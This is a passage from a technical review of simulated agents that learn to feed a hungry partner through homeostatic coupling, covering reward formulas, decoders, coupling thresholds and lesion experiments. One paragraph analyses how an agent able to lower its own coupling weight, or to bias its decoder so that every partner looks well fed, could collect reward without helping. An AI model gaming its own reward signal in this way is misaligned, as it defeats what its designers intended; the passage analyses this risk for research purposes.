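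The accident rule reverses the incentive. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, presumably so that they cannot both end up stranded. While its partner is immobile, a healthy agent is therefore safe from accidents, and it can find its own food. Rescuing the partner brings back the 5% risk. An accident gives an uncoupled agent at the setpoint an immediate reward of −49, so the renewed risk lowers its reward by about 2.3 on average. Even if the partner were certain to rescue the agent in return, it could only undo the harm after a delay, and the accident could not have happened without the first rescue.

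An uncoupled agent that can feed itself therefore does slightly better by not helping. Yet the partner would gain far more from a rescue than the rescuer would lose, so both agents would be better off if each could rely on the other to help. The rules made reciprocity unprofitable for the agent that had to help first, so the absence of helping in the observation-only condition does not show that selfish agents in a two-way relationship fail to discover reciprocity.

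A fairer test would let accidents happen whether or not the partner can move, and would have agents look further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.999, the effective horizon would be about 1,000 steps, and the chance of an accident in that time would be about 39%. An uncoupled agent would then have a reason to keep a reliable rescuer alive. If observation-only agents still let their partners starve, the case for coupling would be much stronger.

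Even then, reciprocity might not get started. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Let r be how much more likely the other player is to cooperate after receiving help than after being refused it. A player gains from cooperating more often only when

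r × b > c

Untrained agents in the field would probably fail this test, because whether an untrained partner shares food doesn't depend on how the other agent treated it. b would also have to be scaled down by the chance that the helper ever needs rescuing. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with b at twice c. When all of them learned at the same rate, the whole population ended up never cooperating. When their learning rates differed, the slow learners stayed willing to reciprocate long enough for the population to settle on a generous form of tit-for-tat, in which players return cooperation and sometimes forgive a refusal. Their players follow much simpler strategies than the field agents do, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that selfish learning can lead to either outcome, depending on details unrelated to empathy.

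### One network for two agents

Yoshida and Man trained both field agents with a single shared network. Sharing a network does not give the agents a common interest. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) describe the method as each agent learning independently while all the policies use the same parameters. Each agent runs the network on its own inputs and keeps its own memory, so the two can do different things at the same moment. Opponents can also share a network, and Terry and colleagues note that in competitive games this amounts to training a program against itself.

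Yoshida and Man cite *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) for the technique. All the agents in that work received the same reward, so anything that helped one helped them all. In Yoshida and Man's field environment, each agent has its own drive and reward.

Coupling rewards an agent at the moment it rescues its partner. Without coupling, when an agent gives food to its immobile partner, the partner's drive falls and the partner receives a large reward, but training credits that reward to what the partner was doing, which was lying still. The rescuer receives no reward for the trip. Both agents' experiences update the same network, but the part of the policy that handles carrying food to a partner learns only from the rescuer's experience.

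Evidence from another setting also suggests that sharing a network does not guarantee cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, all using one network. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and received its own average payoff. Cooperation collapsed as random exploration during training increased, most severely when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Splitting the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. Weng and Lee used a different learning method and a much larger population, so their result does not predict what two agents in a field will do.

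Sharing a network speeds up learning in the field experiment, because each agent's experience trains both. It also makes the two agents follow the same policy. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent an identifying number so that they could specialise, but the field agents' listed inputs include no such identifier. If one agent would rescue its partner in a given situation, the partner would rescue it if their roles were reversed. A coupled agent in the field therefore never meets an uncoupled one, which would accept its help and give none in return.

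## Inferring a partner's need from outward signs

In the experiments described so far, the simulator supplied the Partner's true energy whenever a condition called for it. Animals can't observe one another's internal states directly, and in their 2024 paper Yoshida and Man suggested that future agents might infer these states from emotional behaviour. They tested this idea in their 2025 paper. The Partner displays an outward expression of its energy, and the Possessor has to learn to interpret it. Coupled Possessors learned to help using their own estimates, while Possessors that only observed the Partner again did not learn to help. In the corridor, the researchers unexpectedly also saw some helping when they left the interpreting network untrained.

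### From the Possessor's own expressions to the Partner's

Both agents have the same encoder, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. It turns an agent's internal state into an expression, a list of five numbers that the other agent can observe. Yoshida and Man set the encoder's weights at random, so the five numbers have no built-in meaning. They then kept the weights fixed, so a given energy level always produces the same expression.

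The Possessor also has a self-decoder, a network that mirrors the encoder. It takes in five numbers and returns an estimate of the energy that produced them. The Possessor can't learn to do this by watching the Partner, because it never finds out the Partner's true energy and so has nothing to check its guesses against. But it does know its own energy and its own expression. The self-decoder therefore trains on pairs of these, collected while the Possessor is learning to act. Training minimizes the average squared error of the estimates:

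J(θ) = (1/N) Σ (dec_θ(v_n) − s_n)²

Here θ stands for the decoder's weights, v_n is the Possessor's expression in the nth example, s_n is its true energy at that moment, and N is the number of examples in a batch.

The Possessor then applies the same decoder to the Partner's expression. The result, s̃_partner, is its estimate of the Partner's energy, and the square of that estimate takes the place of the Partner's true drive:

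D = D_possessor + w·s̃_partner²

The decoder's estimate of the Partner's energy does not have to be very accurate to lead to the right choice. In the corridor example from the first section, the Possessor's energy was −0.2 and the Partner's was −0.6. With a coupling weight of 0.5, as before, the Possessor earned 5.23 by passing food and 2.76 by eating it. If the decoder put the Partner's energy at −0.5, which is 0.1 too high, the calculated rewards would be 4.26 for passing and 2.79 for eating, so the Possessor should still pass.

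In the coupling-only condition, the estimate enters only the drive. For the two conditions with observation, Yoshida and Man tried two kinds of input. In type A, the policy network receives the Partner's raw expression and must learn what its five numbers imply. In type B, it receives the decoded energy. They also repeated the experiment with a decoder that kept its random starting weights.

### Results in the two simpler environments

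In the food-sharing environment, Possessors learned to feed the Partner in the coupling-only and full conditions, but not in the observation-only condition. Decoding is easy there because two energy states produce only two expressions. An untrained decoder did not keep the Partner alive longer.

The corridor is a harder test because energy varies continuously. The next table gives the average episode duration in steps when Yoshida and Man tested the Possessors after training.

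| Decoder | Input when the policy observes the Partner | Observation-only | Coupling-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | raw expression (type A) | 356 ± 29 | 2147 ± 558 | 2625 ± 499 |
| Trained | decoded energy (type B) | 342 ± 36 | same | 2812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | raw expression (type A) | 368 ± 31 | 1628 ± 795 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Untrained | decoded energy (type B) | 295 ± 26 | same | 1182 ± 791 |

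The coupling-only condition has one result for each decoder because its policy receives no information about the Partner, either raw or decoded.

The figures after the ± sign are 95% confidence intervals for the average of 20 runs, so they show how precisely the experiment measured each average. The individual runs varied more, with a standard deviation about twice the figure shown.

Yoshida and Man do not state a maximum length for these test episodes. The 2,000-step cap from the food-sharing environment cannot have applied, because several averages are above it. In the full condition with an untrained decoder and raw expressions, episodes averaged 1,125 steps, and the standard deviation must have been about 1,700. Because no episode can last less than zero steps, a spread that wide requires at least one episode of about 3,600 steps or more, so any cap was at least that high.

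With so wide a spread, the average also describes few of the runs. If four Possessors lasted 4,300 steps and the other 16 let their Partners starve after 333, the average would be about 1,126 ± 762 steps, very close to the published figure. The individual durations are not in the paper, so this is only one possible breakdown, but a few long successes among many failures would fit the figure better than 20 moderately helpful Possessors.

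### What training the decoder changed

All the observation-only averages are close to the 333 steps an unfed Partner survives, and even the longest, 368, amounts to about one delivery per episode. The type A policy in this condition doesn't use the decoder, so the 356 and 368 come from two repeats of the same experiment and differ only by chance. As the earlier proof implies, an uncoupled Possessor has no more reason to help when it estimates the Partner's energy than when it knows the exact figure.

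Coupled Possessors with a trained decoder did much better. Keeping a Partner alive for 2,812 steps takes at least 74 deliveries if the Partner starts at the setpoint, while keeping it alive for 1,125 steps takes about 24.

In the full condition, training the decoder added 1,500 steps with raw expressions (approximate 95% interval: about 560 to 2,440) and 1,630 with decoded ones (about 760 to 2,500). Training clearly helped, though the size of the gain is uncertain. In the coupling-only condition, the gain was 519 steps (about −450 to 1,490), which is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

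In type A, the policy receives the Partner's raw expression whether or not the decoder is trained, so the decoder can affect only the reward. The fall in the full condition from 2,625 steps with a trained decoder to 1,125 with an untrained one must therefore come from rewarding the Possessor for the wrong thing. With a trained decoder, Yoshida and Man found no significant difference between types A and B, which suggests that the policy network could interpret the raw expression well enough on its own once the reward was right.

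It is less clear that observing the Partner adds anything to coupling here. Episodes lasted longer on average in both full conditions with a trained decoder than in the coupling-only condition, but the interval for the difference includes zero in type A and barely reaches zero in type B. Episode duration may also be too crude to show a difference, and the average drives that Yoshida and Man reported for the earlier corridor runs would be a better test.

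### Why an untrained decoder might still produce help

Yoshida and Man suggest that the help from untrained decoders may be related to energy being a continuous variable in the corridor, but leave the explanation to further experiments. What follows is a conjecture about how that could work.

An untrained decoder estimates the Partner's energy wrongly, but it always gives the same estimate for the same energy. The encoder and decoder together therefore compute a fixed function g(s) of the Partner's energy, s, and the Possessor earns reward by reducing g(s)². If g is roughly a straight line, a + b·s, then g(s)² is smallest when s equals −a/b, which acts as an accidental setpoint for the Partner. If this setpoint is 0.4, the Possessor earns reward for keeping the Partner somewhat overfed, and the Partner survives. If it is below −1, the Possessor earns reward for letting the Partner starve.

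Whether a Possessor helps would then depend on its random initial weights. Some runs would last a long time and others would end at about the starvation time, which is the kind of spread the intervals imply.

This could also explain why untrained decoders did not lead to helping in the food-sharing environment. With a random decoder, g(s)² may well change too little between High and Low to make up for the meal that the Possessor gives up by passing. In the corridor, the Possessor loses nothing by making deliveries, so even a weak reward could be enough.

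Because g depends on a single number, a researcher could easily check this idea by plotting g for each of the 20 runs and seeing whether the Possessors that helped were the ones with an accidental setpoint inside the survivable range. The idea is also consistent with Sanyal's finding that help disappeared when the coupling channel carried an incorrect partner signal, provided that signal, unlike an untrained decoder's output, did not rise and fall with the partner's real energy.

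### The assumption of similar bodies

A decoder trained on the Possessor's own expressions works on the Partner only because the two share an encoder. Yoshida and Man justify the shared encoder by assuming that animals of the same species express emotion through similar mechanisms, and cite research on the facial expressions of mice and monkeys as evidence that inner states are outwardly visible. That research supports the claim that expressions carry information, but not the stronger claim that one animal can interpret another's expressions by consulting its own.

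If the Partner had a different random encoder, the Possessor's estimates would again be some arbitrary function of the Partner's energy. The results would probably be similar to those for untrained decoders, with some Possessors helping by luck and many not helping.

Smaller mismatches could do harm that is harder to notice. Suppose the Partner shows its hunger less, so that its expression at any energy matches the Possessor's at an energy 0.5 higher. When the Partner's energy is −0.4, the Possessor estimates it at 0.1 and judges the Partner slightly overfed. Passing a meal then changes the coupled part of the reward by −1.44, whereas with a correct estimate the change would be 3.41. The Possessor would learn to keep its Partner at around −0.5, which is hungry but well inside the survivable range, so episodes would still be long. If the offset were greater than 1, the Possessor would have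 no incentive to feed the Partner before it starved.

The Possessor squares its estimate of the Partner's energy, as it does with its own energy, which assumes that both have a setpoint of 0. A Partner that needed to keep its energy at 0.5 would look content to the Possessor at 0, even if the decoder estimated its energy perfectly.

Other attempts to use one agent as a model of another depend on similar assumptions. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, draw on simulation theory, the view in cognitive science that people understand others by using their own decision-making as a model. Their system starts with the network weights of an agent trained to collect food on a grid. It then observes a different agent heading for the edge of the grid while a decoy moves at random, and adjusts the weights to fit the observed behavior. After 35 episodes, it imitated the second agent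 far better than a random walk would and came close to that agent's own performance. The researchers chose two agents with the same structure, and they note that nobody has tested how performance declines as the agents become less alike in architecture or task.

Even with identical bodies, the Possessor may rarely experience severe hunger, and its decoder learns only from energy levels that the Possessor has itself reached. A Possessor acting at random in the corridor collects a meal about every 40 steps. If both agents start at the setpoint, its energy falls by less than 0.2 on average before its Partner starves. A trained Possessor keeps itself close to the setpoint. The decoder would then have to extrapolate from mild to severe hunger. The long episodes suggest that the estimates were good enough, but duration is an indirect measure of accuracy. Comparing the estimates with the Partner's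 true energy, especially near −1, would test their accuracy directly.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave their agent experience of being trapped. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and on some layouts a person is trapped in a vat that the agent can smash. If the agent steps into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends. Tong and colleagues regard this shared experience as the foundation of the agent's empathy towards the trapped person.

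Yoshida and Man did not run the decoder experiment in the open field, where accurate estimates would matter much more for timing a rescue. A Possessor in the corridor can use its own hunger as a guide to its Partner's, but in the field that guide fails whenever one agent has an accident. The field would also partly solve the problem of experience, because each agent has accidents of its own and would learn what its expression is at −0.7.

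### Learning to read need and learning to care about it

In the experiment, an agent built to be affected by its partner's need learns to recognise that need. Yoshida and Man summarize this less exactly, saying that "empathy can be learned". The Possessor learns to convert an expression into an energy level and to act on the reward that follows. The designers made the decoder's output for the Partner part of the Possessor's drive and fixed the coupling weight at 0.5, and training cannot change either choice. In the observation-only condition with decoded input, a Possessor with a trained decoder also had an estimate of its Partner's energy, but it let the Partner starve.

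Coupled Possessors in the earlier experiments learned to help without a decoder, so a decoder is important only when the Partner's energy is hidden. Even then, the untrained decoders in the corridor show that it does not always have to be accurate. The paper's discussion goes further than this evidence when it calls the self-decoder "a crucial factor in the acquisition of prosocial behavior". The decoder result also rests on one study, since Sanyal's replication involved no learning and no decoder.

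Tong and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their agent learns from its own experience how good or bad different situations are, but a term they added to its reward makes another person's situation count. On a layout where rescue required a detour, the agent rescued the trapped person 99.8% of the time with that term and never without it. Kuhn and colleagues separate the two tasks explicitly, describing their present system as purely epistemic, meaning that it only works out what another agent is trying to do. They leave combining the other agent's policy with the system's own to future work.

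For an agent to learn to care, training would have to produce the coupling itself, and the reward in these simulations would discourage that. If a Possessor in the corridor could adjust its own coupling weight while its Partner's energy was −0.6, cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0 would immediately reduce its combined drive by 0.18 and give it a reward of 18, more than three times what it gets from passing a meal. A decoder trained to increase reward would have a similar flaw, because the Possessor could get more reward by learning to see every Partner as well fed. Yoshida and Man avoid both problems by training the decoder only to recover the Possessor's own energy accurately and by keeping the weight out of the agent's control.

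## How strong the coupling must be, and when it fails

Yoshida and Man kept the coupling weight at 0.5 throughout. Sanyal's April 2026 study varied both the weight, λ, and how fast the agents use energy. In a single-decision task, the Possessor switched to sharing at a λ of about 0.91. In a longer task, 0.25 was enough when energy use was low, but no weight that Sanyal tried produced helping when it was higher. The agent in both tasks is a planner that does not learn and has hand-set parameters.

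### A planner that scores its own future state

Sanyal built the agent by extending the one in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026). Sanyal had designed that earlier agent to try out proposed indicators of machine consciousness, without claiming that it was conscious. ReCoN stands for Request Confirmation Network, a network of small units that carry out a routine by sending each other requests and confirmations. "Ipsundrum" is the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's term for a feedback loop that keeps a sensation going after its cause has gone.

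The planner simulates each available action a few steps ahead, in what Sanyal calls a rollout, and gives the predicted internal state a score. In the earlier agent, the core of the score was

score = 2.0·valence − 1.2·arousal − 0.8·salience − 0.4·|body budget − setpoint|

The body budget is the agent's running estimate of its internal resources. The last term, body-budget error, is the distance between that estimate and the setpoint. Valence is higher when the budget is closer to the setpoint. Arousal rises with the demands on the agent and with the error in its predictions about the budget. Salience is the strength of a sensory signal and counts as a penalty. Smaller terms cover events such as touching a hazard or making progress towards a goal.

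One experiment with the earlier agent anticipates the result about helping. Sanyal put the agent in contact with a hazard for one step, removed the hazard, and recorded the actions the agent planned over the next 200 steps. The sensory signal outlasted the contact in both versions of the agent that had the feedback loop. But the version whose score included its internal state (valence, arousal and body-budget error) kept planning cautious turns for about 90 steps, compared with 5 for the other version.

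For the food-sharing study, Sanyal added an energy store and a coupling channel. An agent's energy e changes at each step by

e_next = e − c + m

where c is the energy used per step, called the metabolic load, and m is the energy from a meal, or zero if the agent gets no food. The drive, which Sanyal calls distress, is the shortfall from the setpoint s:

d = max(0, s − e)

The Possessor regulates the combined drive, d_self + λ·d_other, and its valence, arousal and other internal signals respond to that sum. When the Partner is hungry, the Possessor predicts a worse state for itself, and passing food improves that predicted state. The score has no separate term for the Partner's welfare, so Sanyal argues that coupling is more than a relabeled social reward.

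### One meal and one decision

The simpler task gives the Possessor one meal and one choice, EAT or PASS. The Possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20. With only two actions and one step, a program can score both options exactly.

| λ | Score for PASS minus score for EAT | Choice | Possessor's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.400 | EAT | 0.79 | 0.19 |
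| 0.95 | +0.077 | PASS | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The final energies imply that each agent loses 0.01 in the step and that whichever one gets the meal gains 0.25. The two energies add up to 0.98 either way, so the choice only determines who gets the food. The agents' energies differ by 0.60 if the food is eaten and by 0.10 if it is passed.

Without coupling, the Possessor favors EAT over PASS by a wide margin. At λ = 0.95, it favors PASS by less than a fifth of that margin, because this weight is just above the switching point of 0.91. With Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, it would have kept the meal.

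The score difference does not rise linearly with λ. A straight line between the two margins would cross zero at about λ = 0.80. Up to the actual switching point, the difference rises by an average of 0.44 per unit of λ, and from there to 0.95 it rises by about 1.9 per unit. The slope may change because one of the internal signals reaches a limit. λ is therefore hard to read as an exchange rate between the Partner's hunger and the Possessor's own. It sets the weight of the Partner's shortfall in the combined drive, but the formulas for valence, arousal and the rest determine how much that weight affects the choice.

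### A delivery in 18 steps

In the second task, the Possessor has to fetch food, carry it along a corridor with a hazard in the middle, and pass it to the Partner. The planner now compares sequences of actions. Sanyal ran the same four conditions as Yoshida and Man but got only two outcomes.

| | Uncoupled baseline and observation-only | Coupling-only and full |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with helping | 0 | 1 |
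| Step at which the food changes hands | none | 9 |
| Mutual viability | 0.15 | 0.3286 |
| Possessor's final energy | 0.745 | 0.605 |
| Partner's final energy | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Partner's final energy is 0.27 in the coupled run and 0.02 when it is unfed, a difference of exactly one meal. At a loss of 0.01 per step over 18 steps, the unfed Partner must have started at 0.20, as in the one-step task. "Rescue" in this study therefore means only that the Partner finishes with more energy than it started with, in this case 0.07 more. The Partner has not recovered, because at 0.27 it is still badly short of energy and would run out in another 27 steps without a second delivery. It would also have lasted the 18-step episode without the first delivery.

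The mutual viability scores can be reconstructed from the energies. An unfed Partner has an average energy of 0.105 over the 18 steps. If it gets a meal at step 9, counting from zero, the average is 0.230. Dividing each figure by 0.7 gives the published values, 0.15 and 0.3286. The setpoint is therefore probably 0.7, and the measure seems to use the energy of whichever agent is worse off. If so, the doubling of mutual viability reflects the Partner's gain and leaves out what the Possessor gave up.

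In Sanyal's corridor, the Possessor gave up 0.14 units of energy. Part of that was surplus, since an uncoupled Possessor finishes above 0.7, where extra energy has no effect on its drive. The Possessor's final shortfall rose by 0.095, while the Partner's fell by 0.25. In Yoshida and Man's corridor, the Possessor could make deliveries between its own meals and lose nothing. Sanyal's corridor is therefore the better test of whether a coupled agent will accept a loss to help, although the loss is modest and the helper is never in danger.

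### What each lesion rules out

Sanyal then altered one part of a helping agent at a time and reran the agent after each change. Researchers call such an alteration a lesion, by analogy with brain damage.

| Lesion | What changes | Helping | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | nothing | continues | the procedure itself disrupts behaviour |
| Coupling off | the Partner's drive no longer enters the sum | stops | the planner and the other internal signals are enough without coupling |
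| Shuffled partner | the coupling stays on but carries an incorrect partner signal | stops | any added distress makes the agent give food away |

The shuffled signal is the most informative of the three. It counts against the idea that coupling just makes the Possessor's state worse, and that passing food is one of many behaviours that change as a result. This fits how the planner works. The planner compares the predicted results of different actions, so extra distress does not favour passing if it stays the same whatever the Possessor does. Coupling leads to helping only if the planner predicts that passing food will reduce the distress.

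The result of the coupling-off lesion was easier to foresee. Coupling was the only difference between the helping and non-helping scores, so removing it had to restore the selfish choice. A similar lesion in the earlier agent removed the feedback loop and so shortened the lingering signal. Sanyal conceded that this result was partly circular, because the loop produced the lingering signal, and treated the lesion mainly as a check that the program worked as intended. The same applies to the coupling-off lesion.

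Lesioning the coupling would affect the two kinds of agent differently. Sanyal's planner uses the coupling when it makes a decision, so switching it off stops the helping at once. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the coupling acts only through the reward during training. A trained Possessor would go on delivering food if the coupling were switched off without further training, because its network would be unchanged. The corresponding experiment for a learned agent would be to remove the coupling and continue training, to see how quickly the helping disappears.

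### Metabolic load

The corridor results above come from an easy setting. The instructions with the code for Sanyal's *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* set the metabolic load to "low" for the main corridor run. Sanyal repeated the task with medium and high loads over a range of coupling weights.

Under low load, helping appeared at coupling weights of λ = 0.25 and above. Under medium and high load, it did not appear at any weight tested. At the largest weights, the Possessor fared worse. Sanyal reports no clean inverted U across the loads, which one might expect if too little coupling led the Possessor to neglect the Partner and too much led it to neglect itself.

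Sanyal's result shows that coupling can fail but doesn't settle why. The energy equation suggests three possible reasons.

First, a single meal may be too small. At a load of c per step, the Partner uses 18c units of energy over 18 steps, and one meal returns 0.25. The Partner can finish above its starting energy only if c is below 0.25/18, or about 0.014. The low load of 0.01 meets this condition, but at a load of 0.02 even a prompt delivery would not count as a rescue. This explains how rescue can fail when the Possessor delivers, but not why it stopped delivering.

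Helping can also fail because the food would arrive too late. The Partner starts with 0.20 energy and, in the successful run, gets its food at step 9. If it used more than about 0.02 energy per step, it would run out before then. A planner that predicts this would not gain by setting out, however high the weight.

The last possibility is that the Possessor needs the food for itself. Under heavier load its energy falls faster, so it needs more of each meal and has less to spare. A high enough weight on the Partner's state could overcome this, though it would not help if the Partner were out of reach.

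Giving the Possessor more energy at the start should restore helping if its own need is the obstacle, but if time is the obstacle, only a shorter corridor or a better-fed Partner would. Sanyal's sweep changed the load for the task as a whole, so separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies the two agents' energy use independently.

### Why the thresholds are 0.91 and 0.25

A Possessor that needs a λ of 0.91 in one task and at most 0.25 in another may look inconsistent, but the two figures answer different questions. Suppose for simplicity that the Possessor just minimizes the combined drive. It should then help when

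λ × (fall in the Partner's drive) > (rise in its own drive)

with both sides added up over the steps it looks ahead. The threshold is the ratio of the helper's loss to the Partner's gain, and that ratio depends on the task.

The viability figures suggest a setpoint of 0.7 in the one-step task. With that setpoint, the Possessor ends at 0.54 if it passes the meal, a shortfall of 0.16, and has no shortfall if it eats. The Partner's shortfall is 0.51 without the meal and 0.26 with it, so the meal reduces it by 0.25. The coupling threshold is therefore 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. This is also the fraction of the meal that the Possessor could use itself, and the rest would be surplus.

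The next table repeats this calculation for other starting energies.

| Possessor's starting energy | Share of the meal it could use, and so the λ needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0.46 or less | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.65 | 0.24 |

A change of 0.1 in the Possessor's own energy thus moves the threshold from 0.64 to 0.24. The Partner's energy has little effect. As long as the Partner could use the whole meal, the threshold is the same whether the Partner starts at 0.20 or 0.40. This is because the drive is a plain shortfall, so each unit of food does equal good at any energy level below the setpoint.

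Yoshida and Man squared the energy level in their corridor, which makes a meal worth more to a very hungry agent than to a slightly hungry one. If Sanyal's Possessor minimized squared shortfalls, with the same energies and meal, its own drive would rise by 0.026 and the Partner's would fall by 0.193, so the threshold would drop from 0.64 to about 0.13. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing environment, the one-step threshold of 0.1 came instead from the probability that a well-fed Possessor loses its energy while it passes.

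None of these simplified figures matches Sanyal's 0.91. If the score depended only on the combined drive, and always fell as that drive rose, the Possessor would switch from eating to passing where both options leave the same combined drive, which is at 0.64. The higher value means that something else in the score favours eating. This could be arousal, which in the earlier agent reflects the demand on the agent and its prediction error, not how far the budget is from its setpoint. Between 0.64 and 0.91, the Possessor would keep the meal even though passing it would leave a smaller combined drive. This depends on the setpoint being 0.7, but if it is, the planner does not strictly minimize the combined drive, which coupling is supposed to make it regulate.

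In the corridor, the meal makes the Partner's shortfall 0.25 smaller in each of the nine states that remain after the food changes hands. The Possessor's loss builds up more slowly. If it ate nothing after the delivery and lost 0.01 per step, its energy fell from 0.685 to 0.605, and its shortfall averaged 0.055. Dividing 0.055 by 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.22. This rough estimate leaves out anything the Possessor lost on the way and all the other terms in the score, but it shows how the same kind of agent could keep a meal at λ = 0.5 in the one-step task and deliver one at λ = 0.25 in the corridor.

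We therefore can't infer from either threshold how much coupling a different agent would need in a different world. A threshold is meaningful only alongside the energies, the size of the meal, the planning horizon and the formula for the drive. The ratio itself may carry over. Coupled agents should be quickest to help when they have plenty and their partners can make full use of the help, and slowest when both are short.

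### Its value as a replication

Sanyal's study removes one weakness of the earlier experiments by continuing the episode after a Partner fails. A selfish Possessor then gains nothing by preventing the failure, so the Partner's state can affect its choice only through the coupling channel. The study also uses a planner, which is not trained and already has a model of what passing food would do. This removes the worry that an observation-only agent might have learned to help with more training.

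The agreement between the studies is still weaker evidence than it first appears. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, each of the 20 repeats starts from different random weights and goes through different experiences, so the repeats show how often training leads to a given behaviour. Sanyal got the same outcome with all 64 random seeds, but the tasks are deterministic. In the earlier agent's planner, the seed affected the choice of action only by setting the order in which the program considered equally good options. If no close ties arise, all 64 runs are the same run. A helping rate of 1 describes what this program does from this starting point, and it would be a mistake to attach a confidence interval to it. Varying the starting energies, the length of the corridor or the weights in the score would be a better test of robustness.

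Sanyal's four conditions also amount to two. The planner has to predict the Partner's drive to score an action, so coupling gives it the information that Yoshida and Man's coupling-only Possessors lacked. As Sanyal acknowledges, the coupling-only and full conditions therefore give identical results. This means the study cannot confirm the earlier finding that observation makes help more efficient, and it includes no agent whose reward depends on a need it can't perceive.

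The absence of helping in the observation-only condition again follows from the design. As Sanyal points out, setting λ to zero removes the only path from the Partner's state to the score. Repeating the demonstration does not make the general claim about observation any more likely to be true.

The artificial life conference's tentative schedule, *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026), placed the paper in a session on "Artificial Life as Experimental Philosophy", which fairly describes its strengths. The agent is simple enough for a reader to trace a choice from the energy levels to the score, and Sanyal presents it as a way to isolate a mechanism. The partners are passive and can't ask for food, refuse it or return it, so the study provides no evidence about how coupling would work between agents that respond to each other.

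The load sweep's outcome was the hardest to predict from the design. Coupling guaranteed that the Partner's hunger would affect the score, but not that it would affect it enough to make the Possessor help, or that the Possessor would have the food and time to do so. Yoshida and Man's environments could not have revealed these limits, because food there never ran out and one Possessor could always keep two agents fed.

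## Whether coupling differs from a reward for the partner's welfare

In Yoshida and Man's agents, homeostatic coupling is mathematically the same as a reward for the Partner's welfare. Sanyal argues that coupling in the planner is more than such a reward, and the equations partly support this, although the extra effect is odd. Neither design shows whether a coupled agent is looking after its Partner or only relieving its own signal, because no agent in these simulations can stop the signal without helping.

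### Where a partner's need can enter

A partner's need can affect an agent through what the agent observes, the quantity it tries to reduce, or its body. An effect on the body would change the agent's energy or its ability to act.

| Study | Observations | Quantity the agent tries to reduce | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, true energy supplied | the Partner's energy, in the observation-only and full conditions | the Partner's drive, in the coupled conditions | nothing |
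| Yoshida and Man, with a decoder | the Partner's expression or decoded energy, in the same two conditions | the Partner's estimated drive, in the coupled conditions | nothing |
| Sanyal | the Partner's energy | the Partner's distress, in the coupled conditions | nothing, although the Possessor's estimate of its own energy changes |

Nobody has tried a bodily link between agents in these environments. An agent's own energy changes by the same amounts whatever state its Partner is in. A bodily link in the corridor would need another term in the Possessor's energy update, such as a loss of 0.01 × D_partner per step. If the Partner's energy were −0.6, the Possessor would lose 0.0036 per step on top of its usual 0.003.

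Even with no coupling in its reward, such a Possessor would have a reason to take account of its Partner, because the Partner's state would affect the Possessor's next state. The proof that observation cannot change the best policy would therefore no longer apply. But the Possessor might still eat more often instead of helping. Each of its meals would last 15 steps instead of 33, but a meal takes only two steps to collect and eat. With coupling in the reward, eating more often would not be enough, because the Possessor's own eating does not lower the Partner's drive.

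### The coupled reward as a sum of two rewards

The reward in Yoshida and Man's agents is the fall in the combined drive, D_possessor + w·D_partner. Since the combined drive is a weighted sum, its fall is a weighted sum too:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})
= β(D_possessor,t − D_possessor,t+1) + w·β(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1)
= r_possessor + w·r_partner

Here r_partner is the reward the Partner would receive if it were itself a homeostatic agent. In the earlier corridor example, the Possessor received a reward of 5.23 for passing food to a Partner at −0.6. That is −0.12 for its own growing hunger plus half of r_partner, which was 10.70.

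If a programmer replaced the coupling with a bonus of w·r_partner for the Possessor, every reward would be the same, so training would produce the same agent. No experiment on these agents could distinguish the two descriptions. In their 2024 paper, Yoshida and Man describe coupling as a term "in the individual's reward function". With a decoder, the equivalence still holds, but the bonus is for the Partner's welfare as the Possessor estimates it.

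Because the coupled reward is homeostatic, the Possessor's bonus for giving a meal is larger the hungrier the Partner is, and giving one to a Partner at the setpoint lowers the Possessor's reward by 0.47. A fixed bonus for every PASS would instead encourage the Possessor to feed a Partner that is already full.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) explicitly includes another agent's reward in what its agent pursues. The agent estimates that reward by imagining itself in the other's position, assuming that their rewards are alike. A "selfishness" setting determines how much the estimate counts. The agent is an ordinary selfish learner when the setting is 1, and pursues only what it believes to be the other's reward when the setting is near 0. If the setting works as a weighted average, Yoshida and Man's coupling weight of 0.5 corresponds to a selfishness of two thirds. The paper distinguishes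 understanding another agent's situation, which it calls "empathy", from deciding whether to act on that understanding, which it calls "ethics" and which is where the coupling weight would belong.

According to Sanyal, prosocial behaviour in artificial agents is trivial if, for example, their reward function already contains another agent's welfare. By that standard, the helping in Yoshida and Man's experiments is trivial, although Sanyal calls their central result strong.

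### Sanyal's case that coupling is more than a bonus

Sanyal maintains that coupling in the planner is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". A bonus would add a term to the score by which the planner chooses actions:

J_welfare = J_self + b·U_partner

where J_self is the score for the agent's own internal state, U_partner measures the Partner's welfare, and b is its weight. Sanyal uses no such term. The Partner's distress enters earlier, as part of the coupled distress d_self + λ·d_other.

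But in the food-sharing study the body-budget error, which the planner does score, is the coupled distress. It has a weight of −0.4, so the score contains

−0.4·d_self − 0.4λ·d_other

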